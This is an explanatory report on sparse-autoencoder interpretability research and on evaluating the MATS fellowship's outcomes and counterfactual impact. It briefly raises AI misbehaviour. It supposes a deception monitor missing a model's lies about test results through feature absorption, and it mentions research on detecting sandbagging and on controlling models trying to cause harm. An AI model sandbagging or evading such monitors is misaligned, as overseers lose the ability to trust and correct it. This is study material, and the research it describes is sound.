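In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of one important layer's contribution, and matching that took many more neurons. However, adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer. The method also takes each head's attention as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

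Transcoders have since gained some support as a replacement for SAEs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose titled *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

### Feature absorption

A feature that looks easy to interpret can fail to activate when it clearly should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered why in *A is for Absorption*, a LASR Labs project. They studied a simple property, a word's first letter, because they could always check the right answer.

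One Gemma Scope SAE had a feature that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A second feature, which responded only to "short", was active instead. When the team disabled this second feature, the model lost the information that "short" begins with S. Disabling it had almost no effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, which showed that the narrow feature had absorbed the general one.

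The sparsity penalty causes this. If the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for "short" is (0, 1), the word "short" produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2α. If its "short" feature instead points diagonally, along (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can use that feature alone at strength 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty is 1.41α. Training therefore favors switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever the word is "short".

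The team reproduced absorption in artificial data containing four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

To measure absorption in real models, they trained linear probes to recognize first letters. They then looked for words where a probe identified the letter correctly, but the SAE's feature for that letter did not activate and a different feature carried the information. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other people had released. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The measure probably underestimates the problem because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information.

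The same thing should happen whenever one property implies another, including with properties more important than a word's first letter. Suppose a company monitors a deception feature. If lying about test results has its own feature, the general deception feature might not activate in those cases, and examples of it working correctly wouldn't reveal the gap.

### No single list of features

Cunningham and colleagues had described the ambitious goal of using SAEs to list all of a model's features, which could help guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous. The features on such a list shouldn't break down into simpler ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Sharkey and Nanda, tested whether SAEs provide such a list.

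They first took features from a large SAE and added them to a smaller one, one at a time. Many of these features improved the reconstruction, which meant the small SAE had been missing something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse, because the small SAE already had a version of them and now counted the same information twice. They used SAEs with up to 98,304 features and found no size at which the list of features seemed complete.

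They then tested whether the features in large SAEs could be broken down further by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To check that these breakdowns made sense, they showed GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

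The sparsity penalty explains this result too. If a model represents three colors and three shapes separately, a small SAE can have six features and use two for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. This is sparser, but it hides that the model represents color and shape as separate properties.

The parts may not be basic either. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity penalty, and it accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. Leask and colleagues didn't claim to have found the right units and were unsure whether any exist. They advised researchers to try SAEs of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

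### Two repairs

Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask also worked on better training methods. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) thanked MATS for facilitating their work. They started from the TopK SAE, which keeps the k strongest features for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty, so it uses as many features for a simple token as for a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead.

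Suppose k is 2 and one token has feature strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 1, while a second has 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest strengths overall, so the first token gets three features (9, 8 and 7) and the second gets one (3), which still averages two per token.

BatchTopK used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. It reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU, another design, on GPT-2, but the comparison on Gemma was mixed. The paper didn't test whether people found BatchTopK's features easier to interpret, and the method wasn't meant to prevent absorption.

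Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) addressed absorption directly in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls because each SAE contains several smaller ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set of 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

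If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later, the smallest SAE can't use the "short" feature. Its reconstruction would get worse if "starts with S" switched off on the word "short", so the general feature stays on. The table compares the two designs on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
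| Features needed to recognize a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer than for a standard SAE. The extra time seems worthwhile for removing most of the absorption, at least on first letters.

Two training runs of a Matryoshka SAE may still produce different features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The design's advantage also depends on the test. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), classifiers that used a single feature from either a Matryoshka or a BatchTopK SAE were about 77% accurate. Both designs were still in use in 2026. That paper used both as baselines, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used BatchTopK for every SAE it trained.

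### SAELens, Neuronpedia and other shared tools

SAELens is a software library for training sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues used it for their experiment on artificial data and credit it to Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin. All three have ties to the programs. Chanin was a lead author of the LASR Labs project, Bloom listed both LASR Labs and the organization Decode Research as affiliations, and Nanda had mentored Tigges through MATS. Dunefsky and Chlenski thanked Bloom for advice on using and extending the library.

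Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up an SAE feature. Each feature has a page showing the text that activates it most and the next tokens it makes more or less likely. Johnny Lin created the site, and several papers also credit Bloom. Lin added the attention SAEs from GPT-2 small early on, and Kissane and colleagues said this helped them interpret features quickly. Callum McDougall wrote a separate tool that produces similar pages.

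Many of the same people, including Lin, Bloom, Tigges, Chanin, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, built SAEBench, a set of standard tests for comparing SAEs. The Matryoshka comparison used it. Without common tests, each group could have chosen measures that favored its own design.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for finding circuits. Researchers normally can't tell whether such a method has found the right circuit, because nobody knows for certain how the model works. The team therefore trained 86 small transformers whose circuits they had chosen in advance. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, had joined MATS as a mentor the previous winter, but none of the authors listed MATS as an affiliation.

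They began with a short program and assigned each of its steps to a component of the network. During training, they swapped in a component's activation from another input, as in activation patching, and made the same swap in the program. The loss penalized any difference between the two results. An earlier version of this technique let components with no assigned step affect the answer. The new version also swapped those components' activations and penalized the network if its answer changed.

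The team used 16 of InterpBench's networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly outperformed another method that earlier tests couldn't distinguish from it. But each network performs only one task and has too few features for superposition, so InterpBench in this form can't show whether an SAE finds the right features.

### How do SAEs compare with simpler methods?

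Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs has faded, and Nanda himself has moved away from them. One reason is that simpler methods often work as well when researchers already know what they are looking for. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that no Gemma Scope SAE recognized first letters as well as a linear probe did.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews. They trained classifiers on SAE features and on ordinary activations from the larger Gemma 2 model. SAEs seemed to have an advantage when the classifier could use a feature's highest value anywhere in the text. But much of this advantage disappeared when the classifiers trained on ordinary activations could also draw on the whole text. The review cautions that unequal access to the text doesn't explain every disagreement between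 studies, which also differ in their models, features and classifiers.

Results on steering are more favorable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, and cites 2025 work which found that they steer well if researchers select the right features. Other recent papers still find faults. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the problems that a few unusually large activations cause. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) criticizes both linear probes and SAEs because they fail on new combinations of familiar features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs even beat random baselines.

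Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labeled examples, so it can find features that researchers haven't thought to look for. Nobody had trained a probe to detect whether a name came after "and", because nobody had guessed that this mattered. An SAE is still a sensible place to start when researchers don't know what to look for, as long as they then test the answer without it.

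## What did scholars publish, and where did they go?

Most former MATS scholars who answer surveys have published research, and MATS says that 75% to 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. MATS doesn't report these results separately for interpretability. The main evidence there is Nanda's own count of his scholars' papers and jobs, along with what is publicly known about individual scholars' careers.

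### Publications

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication (45%) was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Posts there aren't peer-reviewed, so the survey doesn't show how many scholars had written a peer-reviewed paper.

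MATS also followed up on the scholars in its spring 2024 extension. About 75% published their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS describes its 57% figure for papers in two incompatible ways. In its summary, it says a conference accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of all the scholars. Later it says about 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

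Of the extension's 36 scholars, only 16 answered the survey at the end and 18 answered the follow-up about five months later. If the 57% comes from those 18 people, the two versions differ by only about two scholars. Either way, the sample is too small to give a reliable acceptance rate.

A larger survey shows how much alumni's publication results depend on how long after the program MATS asks. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni reported what they had published since the program. MATS breaks down the results for 106 of them by their last cohort. The table combines people who left after the research phase with those who continued into the extension.

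| Last cohort | Respondents | Published anything | Had a paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The summer 2025 scholars had published least, as expected, because many were still working on their projects. The differences between the older cohorts mean little, since ten people are too few to represent a cohort of 60. MATS also treats these results as an upper bound, because successful alumni who still feel involved are more likely to answer.

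In August 2025, Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, counting only interpretability work. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences, though many of the MATS papers were too new to have finished peer review. Almost all the scholars in his recent cohorts had been joint first authors of at least one conference paper.

That is about 0.6 papers for each person he mentored. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported 446 participants and more than 150 papers, or about 0.34 each. Nanda's scholars therefore seem to publish more than the MATS average, but the comparison is rough. Some MATS participants work on policy, where papers are less common. Nanda has also helped people who never got past his exploration phase write papers, and he may have counted those papers without including the people among the 50.

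By late 2026, MATS counted 631 participants, more than 220 papers and over 19,000 citations. It reported an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. These totals don't show how much of the work scholars did. For example, MATS's list of research includes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 others, and names one of them, Joseph Miller, as the MATS fellow. If the totals are based on that list, this paper counts as much as one that two scholars wrote with their mentor.

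### Jobs

The main employment figures look very different from one another at first.

| Group | Date | Number of people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS cohorts | early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 | 49% working or interning on alignment, 29% researching it independently |
| Spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time in AI safety, 22% doing some related work, 17% without a job |
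| People Nanda had mentored | August 2025 | about 50 | 7 doing interpretability at frontier labs, 2 leading teams at the UK AI Security Institute |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | autumn 2025 | not stated | 80% in AI safety or security |
| MATS alumni from before 2026 | 2026 | not stated | 75% in AI safety or security |

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests such models. Only Nanda's figures are specifically about interpretability scholars. The first survey is an especially poor guide to them, because two of its four cohorts came before MATS had interpretability streams. MATS says interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among respondents who planned to stay in research, but gives no number.

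The extension follow-up has the most detail on what people were doing. Of the 18 who answered, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programs and three had no job. MATS says 6% were at technical safety organizations but later says about 17% found work at established organizations. The larger figure probably includes other kinds of employer. It would represent three people, who together with one person who co-founded an organization and one who was gaining experience in industry would bring the total to 18.

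Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, and several had tried, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned this and succeeded. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety, and at least one who had aimed for such a lab was unemployed in December.

MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its support for departing scholars. It blamed a lack of backup plans, gaps in technical skill and the difficulty of moving from a supervised program to a job in industry. At the end of the extension, most scholars had worried about their technical readiness, including top labs' requirement of three to five years of engineering experience. Some also had visa problems.

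Kidd described the same difficulty from the employers' side in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and hiring managers had money but couldn't find enough people who met their standard. One manager on that team supervised 18 people. A fast-growing team therefore wants recruits who can soon lead others, and Kidd thought this was why many people who retrain still can't get hired. A ten-week project and an extension don't give most people the experience they need to lead others.

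### How the figures fit together

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The first survey's 49% and 29% add up to 78% doing some kind of alignment work. The extension's 61% includes only people who worked on AI safety full-time, and adding the 22% who did some related work brings it to 83%. By the broader definition, the two groups did about equally well, and both figures are close to MATS's later claim of 80%.

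A broad definition of "working on alignment" can hide large differences in people's situations, because it includes both someone with a permanent job and someone living on a six-month grant. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

The figures for frontier labs seem to conflict mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Nanda's seven people came from several cohorts over about three years, whereas MATS contacted the extension scholars after five months. At Nanda's rate of seven out of 50, or 14%, a group of 18 would eventually include two or three people at frontier labs, so it isn't surprising that none had got there as planned within five months. Nanda also runs an interpretability team at a frontier lab and had hired at least one of the seven.

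Nanda lists successes but doesn't say what the other 40 or so people were doing, so his figures don't give an employment rate. Wiblin repeated the numbers for people mentored and people at frontier companies in an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, but this isn't an independent check.

In autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 worked in the field. In 2026, it gave a figure of 75% for everyone from before 2026. The drop could come entirely from including newer alumni, who have had less time to find a job. For example, if 80% of 300 older alumni and 65% of 150 newer ones worked in the field, the overall figure would be 75%. Some of the older alumni may also have left.

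Of the 98 MATS scholars in summer 2025, 75 continued into a six-month extension, which complicates any count of recent alumni. If MATS counted them as working in AI safety, its career figures would partly reflect its own funding.

### People who don't answer

Non-response could change the 2024 result a lot. Of the roughly 157 alumni in the four cohorts, 72 answered, and 56 of those worked on alignment. The real share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on it, to about 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

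In the discussion below the survey results, MATS said it was also looking up where every alumnus worked, since this information is usually public. MATS gives no method with the later figures, but if they come from this research, non-response should affect them less.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay independently checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay called this figure "directional", having produced it quickly with AI tools and personal judgment about which jobs counted. It covers only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest don't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. One reader suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list it, which would bias the result in the same way as a survey.

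In Clay's data, 15% of the 218 MATS alumni had done another fellowship before MATS, and 7% did one afterward. Only 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. People probably leave some less selective programs off their profiles, so the true numbers are higher. Still, the route from bootcamp to mentored project seems less common than the order of the programs would suggest.

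### How many work on making AI more capable?

Some alumni went on to work on capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful rather than safer. One respondent to the 2024 survey (1.4%) gave this answer, as did two more alumni from the same cohorts after MATS had stopped collecting data. Including those two would raise the share to 4.1%, though MATS considered this misleading because it had left out other late answers too. Two of the three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

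Later estimates are higher. A MATS staff member said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If 75% of alumni work in safety, about 9% would work in capabilities. Clay estimated that about 30 people from the nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

These figures don't show the total number of alumni at frontier labs, because people on those companies' safety teams usually count as working on alignment. They also don't show whether interpretability scholars go into capabilities work more or less often than other scholars.

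### Individual careers

Arthur Conmy was in Nanda's stream in summer 2023, then worked for Nanda at Google DeepMind, where by August 2025 he led the applied interpretability team. He has since moved to Anthropic, according to the MATS page *Arthur Conmy*. As a MATS mentor, he interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda can't take on, so a candidate who narrowly misses a place with Nanda may get one with Conmy.

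Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne and joined Nanda's stream in winter 2023-24. Besides working on SAELens, Bloom maintained TransformerLens for a time and mentored the LASR Labs team that discovered feature absorption, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. Bloom now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute and is probably one of the two team leaders in Nanda's count. Bloom's team recently published research on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

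Counting only the scholars in interpretability streams would miss Jesse Hoogland and Nina Panickssery, who both had Hubinger as a mentor. Hoogland joined Hubinger's MATS stream on deceptive AI in winter 2022-23 and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. According to MATS, Hoogland then helped organize two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Hoogland now directs Timaeus, which works on that agenda. Panickssery worked on steering language models. The steering paper won an award at ACL, a major language-processing conference, and Panickssery joined Anthropic.

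Others stayed in AI safety but did not continue in interpretability. Cody Rushing, who helped explain copy suppression in summer 2023, went on to research AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, with Redwood Research. Jay Bailey, who did not get past Nanda's training phase, later tested advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute and is now at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Both count as successes for MATS but not as additions to the interpretability field.

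People who leave AI safety altogether are harder to trace, because the programs mostly publish profiles of those who stayed. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one anonymous respondent who had become a postdoctoral researcher on subjects unrelated to alignment but still thought about alignment in their spare time. The survey gives neither the person's stream nor their reason for changing subject. Another respondent said the program had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community and reduced their interest in it.

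### Organizations that alumni founded

In autumn 2025, MATS said that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. This figure counts people, so three alumni who start one company together count three times, and it isn't limited to interpretability. Alumni founded at least four organizations that have done interpretability work: Hoogland's Timaeus, Rumbelow's Leap Laboratories, Apollo Research, and Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

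Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, was another of Hubinger's scholars in winter 2022-23. He already had a machine learning background from his doctorate and had published several posts on mechanistic interpretability.

MATS says that one of its scholars co-founded Decode Research but doesn't name them. One MATS account puts the scholar in the spring 2024 extension, and another puts them in the summer 2024 cohort. The scholar was probably Bloom, who was in the winter cohort just before the extension and has listed Decode as an affiliation.

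Other alumni founded Cadenza Labs, an alignment organization, and PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for provoking bad behavior in models.

The programs' lists of founders overlap, so adding up the organizations they list would count some of them twice. AI Safety Camp's list, for example, also includes founders of Apollo and Leap Laboratories.

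## How much would have happened without the programs?

Between 75% and 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are there because of MATS. In 2023 the program admitted about one applicant in seven, and mentors picked people with research ability and commitment, which AI safety employers also look for. Some scholars would therefore have entered the field without the program.

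Suppose a program admits 60 people and 48 of them (80%) later work in the field. If 42 of the 48 would have done so anyway, the program added six researchers. If only 18 would have, it added 30. The placement rate is 80% in both cases, so measuring the program's effect requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without it (the counterfactual).

### What scholars said they would have done

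MATS asked two cohorts about this directly.

| Without MATS | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Research without a mentor | 50% | 24% |
| Research with a mentor | 13 scholars | 13% |
| Job at a tech company | 41% | 21% |
| Studying alone | 46% | not reported |
| Taking classes | not reported | 13% |

The columns aren't comparable because summer scholars could give several answers, while winter scholars were asked to pick the most likely one (though according to MATS's summary, they could also give several). The winter answers are easier to interpret. About 37% of winter scholars expected to be doing alignment research anyway, so MATS could make their work better or faster but did not bring them into the field.

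Most of the scholars who would have had a mentor without MATS were students. Rocket and colleagues count ten students among the 13 such scholars in summer 2023, and the eight in the winter included four undergraduates and three graduate students. One summer scholar would have worked with the same mentor remotely, but doubted that anything would have come of it. Another summer scholar would have helped with research to make models more capable, so MATS may have changed the direction of that scholar's career. A winter scholar would have joined the Astra Fellowship instead.

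These answers cover only one season. Someone who would have spent the winter at a software company might have applied for a safety job in the spring, and someone who would have done independent research might have run out of money and quit.

In summer 2023, 17 of the 60 scholars also compared MATS with what they would have done instead. Nine said they would have spent the time "somewhat less usefully" and eight said "much less usefully". Few people are likely to say otherwise just after giving up a summer for the program.

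### "Possibly" or "probably"

The figure MATS cites most often comes from its 2024 alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a much weaker answer than "probably". A scholar who would have written the same paper unless something went wrong could honestly choose "possibly".

It also isn't clear whom the 78% covers. It can't be all 72 respondents, because 78% of them is 56 people and only about 49 had published anything. If it covers those 49, about 38 gave one of the two answers. Suppose "probably" means a 75% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "possibly" means a 25% chance. Then about 29 people would have had no such publication if all 38 chose "probably", and about 10 if all 38 chose "possibly". MATS doesn't give the split, so the survey is consistent with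 either number.

Ten percent of alumni said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% said it made the publication much better. Respondents could evidently choose conflicting answers. One person who had organized two conferences said that they probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but also that it sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months.

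MATS also asked alumni who had got past a first job interview whether the program had helped. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing. About half said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them something to show employers. But some of the alumni it helped might have got jobs without it.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and treats this as possibly the most important finding in MATS's report. Thomas-Walters argues that people who would work unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but alumni answered knowing what the program had done for them, and even without a stipend it would have given them housing, an office and a mentor. Some may have been willing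 to accept those terms because they had no other way into the field.

### Founders and shared credit

The clearest individual claims come from people who started organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, said that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", because the program gave him time to develop an agenda and introduced him to his first colleagues. Jesse Hoogland made a weaker claim about Timaeus, that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway but MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

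Hobbhahn also called his earlier personal grants very important, and credited the donors who provided Apollo's starting money and the people who encouraged him to try. If Apollo needed all of this support, each supporter can truthfully claim that it wouldn't exist without them, and a funder who added up the claims would count Apollo several times. Two programs can also list the same person as a success. In the comments on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, one reader described getting a start in alignment at the camp, then attending MATS and its extension, then doing a year of independent research.

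### Alumni who described harm or delay

MATS also asked alumni whether the program had made any of their outcomes worse. Many said no. MATS quotes several who said yes but doesn't report how many did.

- One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder.
- One would have spent more time learning to code, though they might have used some of that time on theoretical research instead.
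- One found that the research proposal and a short talk took a lot of time away from research.
- One had slightly strained relations with their doctoral supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated.
- One would have preferred to attend a year later, after learning more machine learning at ARENA, and worried that having already attended would count against them.

Another respondent said MATS was probably why they were going into technical research, and was less than 70% sure this was good. That person would count as a success in a placement rate, as would the engineer if they stayed in AI safety.

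### What the mentors gave up

Mentors could have spent the time on their own research. In winter 2023-24, 74% of the mentors who answered said mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no time for during the program. Some mentors would have mentored anyway, in another program.

From mentors' answers to questions about research management, MATS calculated that they valued a productive hour at about $690 on average. At two hours a week for ten weeks, a scholar would use about $13,800 worth of a mentor's time, on top of the $35,000 that MATS later asked donors for per additional scholar. The hourly figure comes from at most about 15 mentors' answers to hypothetical questions, but it suggests that mentors' time is a large part of the real cost.

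Far fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. One mentor valued the practice at supervising more than the research, and thought it had put them three to six months ahead as a mentor.

Others named work that they believed would not exist without the programs. One cited a project on benchmarks for interpretability that was then under way. This may be InterpBench, which came out a few months later. Another, probably Turner, credited MATS with the maze research and "the whole line of steering vectors" that followed it.

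A third mentor was more careful, guessing that two fewer people would have done a fellowship of this kind if the mentor had not taken part. Those would not necessarily have been the two people the mentor supervised, since the mentor believed at least one of them had an offer from someone else in the same role.

### Would someone else have done it?

Even if MATS scholars would not have produced a result without the program, someone else might have. Cunningham and colleagues' paper on sparse autoencoders appeared within weeks of Anthropic's, so without it the field would have had the main finding almost as soon. Nanda points out that his scholars' paper on transcoders came nine months before Anthropic's well-known work on them. The scholars' paper sped up the field by at most nine months if Anthropic would have developed the method on its own, and by more if Anthropic built on their work. Negative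 results such as feature absorption may depend more on who happens to look, since a company has less reason to search for faults in a method it is promoting, but nobody has tested this.

Thomas-Walters points out that a job placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programs had published anything on the second condition. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 and says the real shortages are of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. If so, many junior positions would have been filled anyway. But Kidd describes hiring managers who have money and can't find good enough people, which suggests that some jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, though only those that went to candidates who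 met a high standard.

A program can also be useful without changing anyone's career. One reader of the audit argued that employers save time if a fellowship has already picked out the strong candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have taken to find the same person without the program.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Surveys of participants can't settle how much would have happened without the programs, because participants can't know what they would have done otherwise. A better test would compare them with rejected applicants.

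A fairer way to estimate a program's effect is to compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, since the two groups are probably about equally good. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would be unfair because the admitted were better applicants on average. If those who barely got in do much better afterward than those who barely missed out, the program is the likely reason. Statisticians call the full version of this method a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators.

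Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works best when selection near the cutoff is uncertain, as it is here. Nanda tells applicants that his assessment is "still super noisy". Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings often shifted by a point or more out of ten, and one of the two who did best had first been rated "below average".

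Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with past cohorts:

1. Take the scores or rankings from an old admissions round.
2. Pick out the people just above and just below the line.
3. Look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and who had published.
4. Compare the two groups.

The program could do most of step 3 using LinkedIn and conference proceedings, without a survey. It would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Other readers added that whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was admitted, and that the program should publish its definitions before looking at any results.

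### How many people would it take?

Suppose there are 40 people on each side of the line, and the true chances of working in AI safety later are 80% above it and 50% below it. Luck would move the measured gap around its true value of 30 percentage points. The standard error measures how much:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.10

By the usual convention, a gap counts as evidence of a real difference if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 20 points here. If the true gap were 30 points, a study would detect it about 84% of the time.

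Now suppose the true chances are 80% and 65%. The study would detect this 15-point difference only if the measured gap reached about 19 points. That would happen only about a third of the time, even though a program that moved 15 people in every 100 into the field would be well worth knowing about. The study would need about 136 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The full method needs even more, because it also has to account for how scores affect people's chances of entering the field on each side of the line.

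Nanda takes about eight people per round, so collecting 40 would take five rounds. He also judges them in pairs. If partners always had the same outcome, 40 people would provide no more information than 20 people judged individually, and the chance of detecting even the 30-point gap would fall to about 55%. Most programs would therefore have to pool their data.

### Why Nanda's near-misses are an imperfect comparison

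People who narrowly miss Nanda's research phase have already had five weeks of training, including the sprint. The median participant rates those weeks as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In summer 2025, some of those who did not advance wrote papers with Nanda's help, and five found other MATS mentors through the training.

Comparing the near-misses with his scholars would therefore understate the effect of the whole stream. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of entering the field with no help, 60% after the training and 80% after the research phase. The comparison would show a gap of 20 points, when the stream had added 40. Near-misses who went on to another MATS mentor would shrink the gap further.

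Using the earlier cut-off, between the application task and the training, would avoid this, because people just below it have done only the task. But only about a quarter of those who get into the training go on to the research phase, and people just above the cut-off are probably the least likely to, so the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the training.

Rejected MATS applicants can also reapply or go to another program. Comparing them with accepted applicants would then show what MATS adds when LASR Labs, Astra and SPAR also exist. That is useful to a donor choosing among the programs, but it doesn't show their combined effect.

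### Objections from the programs

Kidd argued in the comments on the audit that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the deciding factor in every case. People with a better option, such as an immediate job offer, would presumably take it. If so, scholars had nothing better at the time, but they might have found something within six months. Thomas-Walters replied that the cut-off comparison can also measure speed, using the time each group takes to find a first job.

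Kidd objected more strongly to another reader's proposal to admit some applicants by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own scholars, the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd thinks there may be only a few years before AI matches people at most work. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past decisions, which wouldn't change anyone's admission.

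Someone who works on the bootcamp ML4Good raised a different problem, that most of a program's value may come from its three best participants, who are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data. The cut-off comparison can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it can't show whether the program made its strongest scholars better.

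### Has anyone run the comparison?

No program or funder seems to have published a comparison group. None of the 17 programs in the audit, which included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, had done so, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. In response to the audit, ML4Good released an impact assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group. It aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

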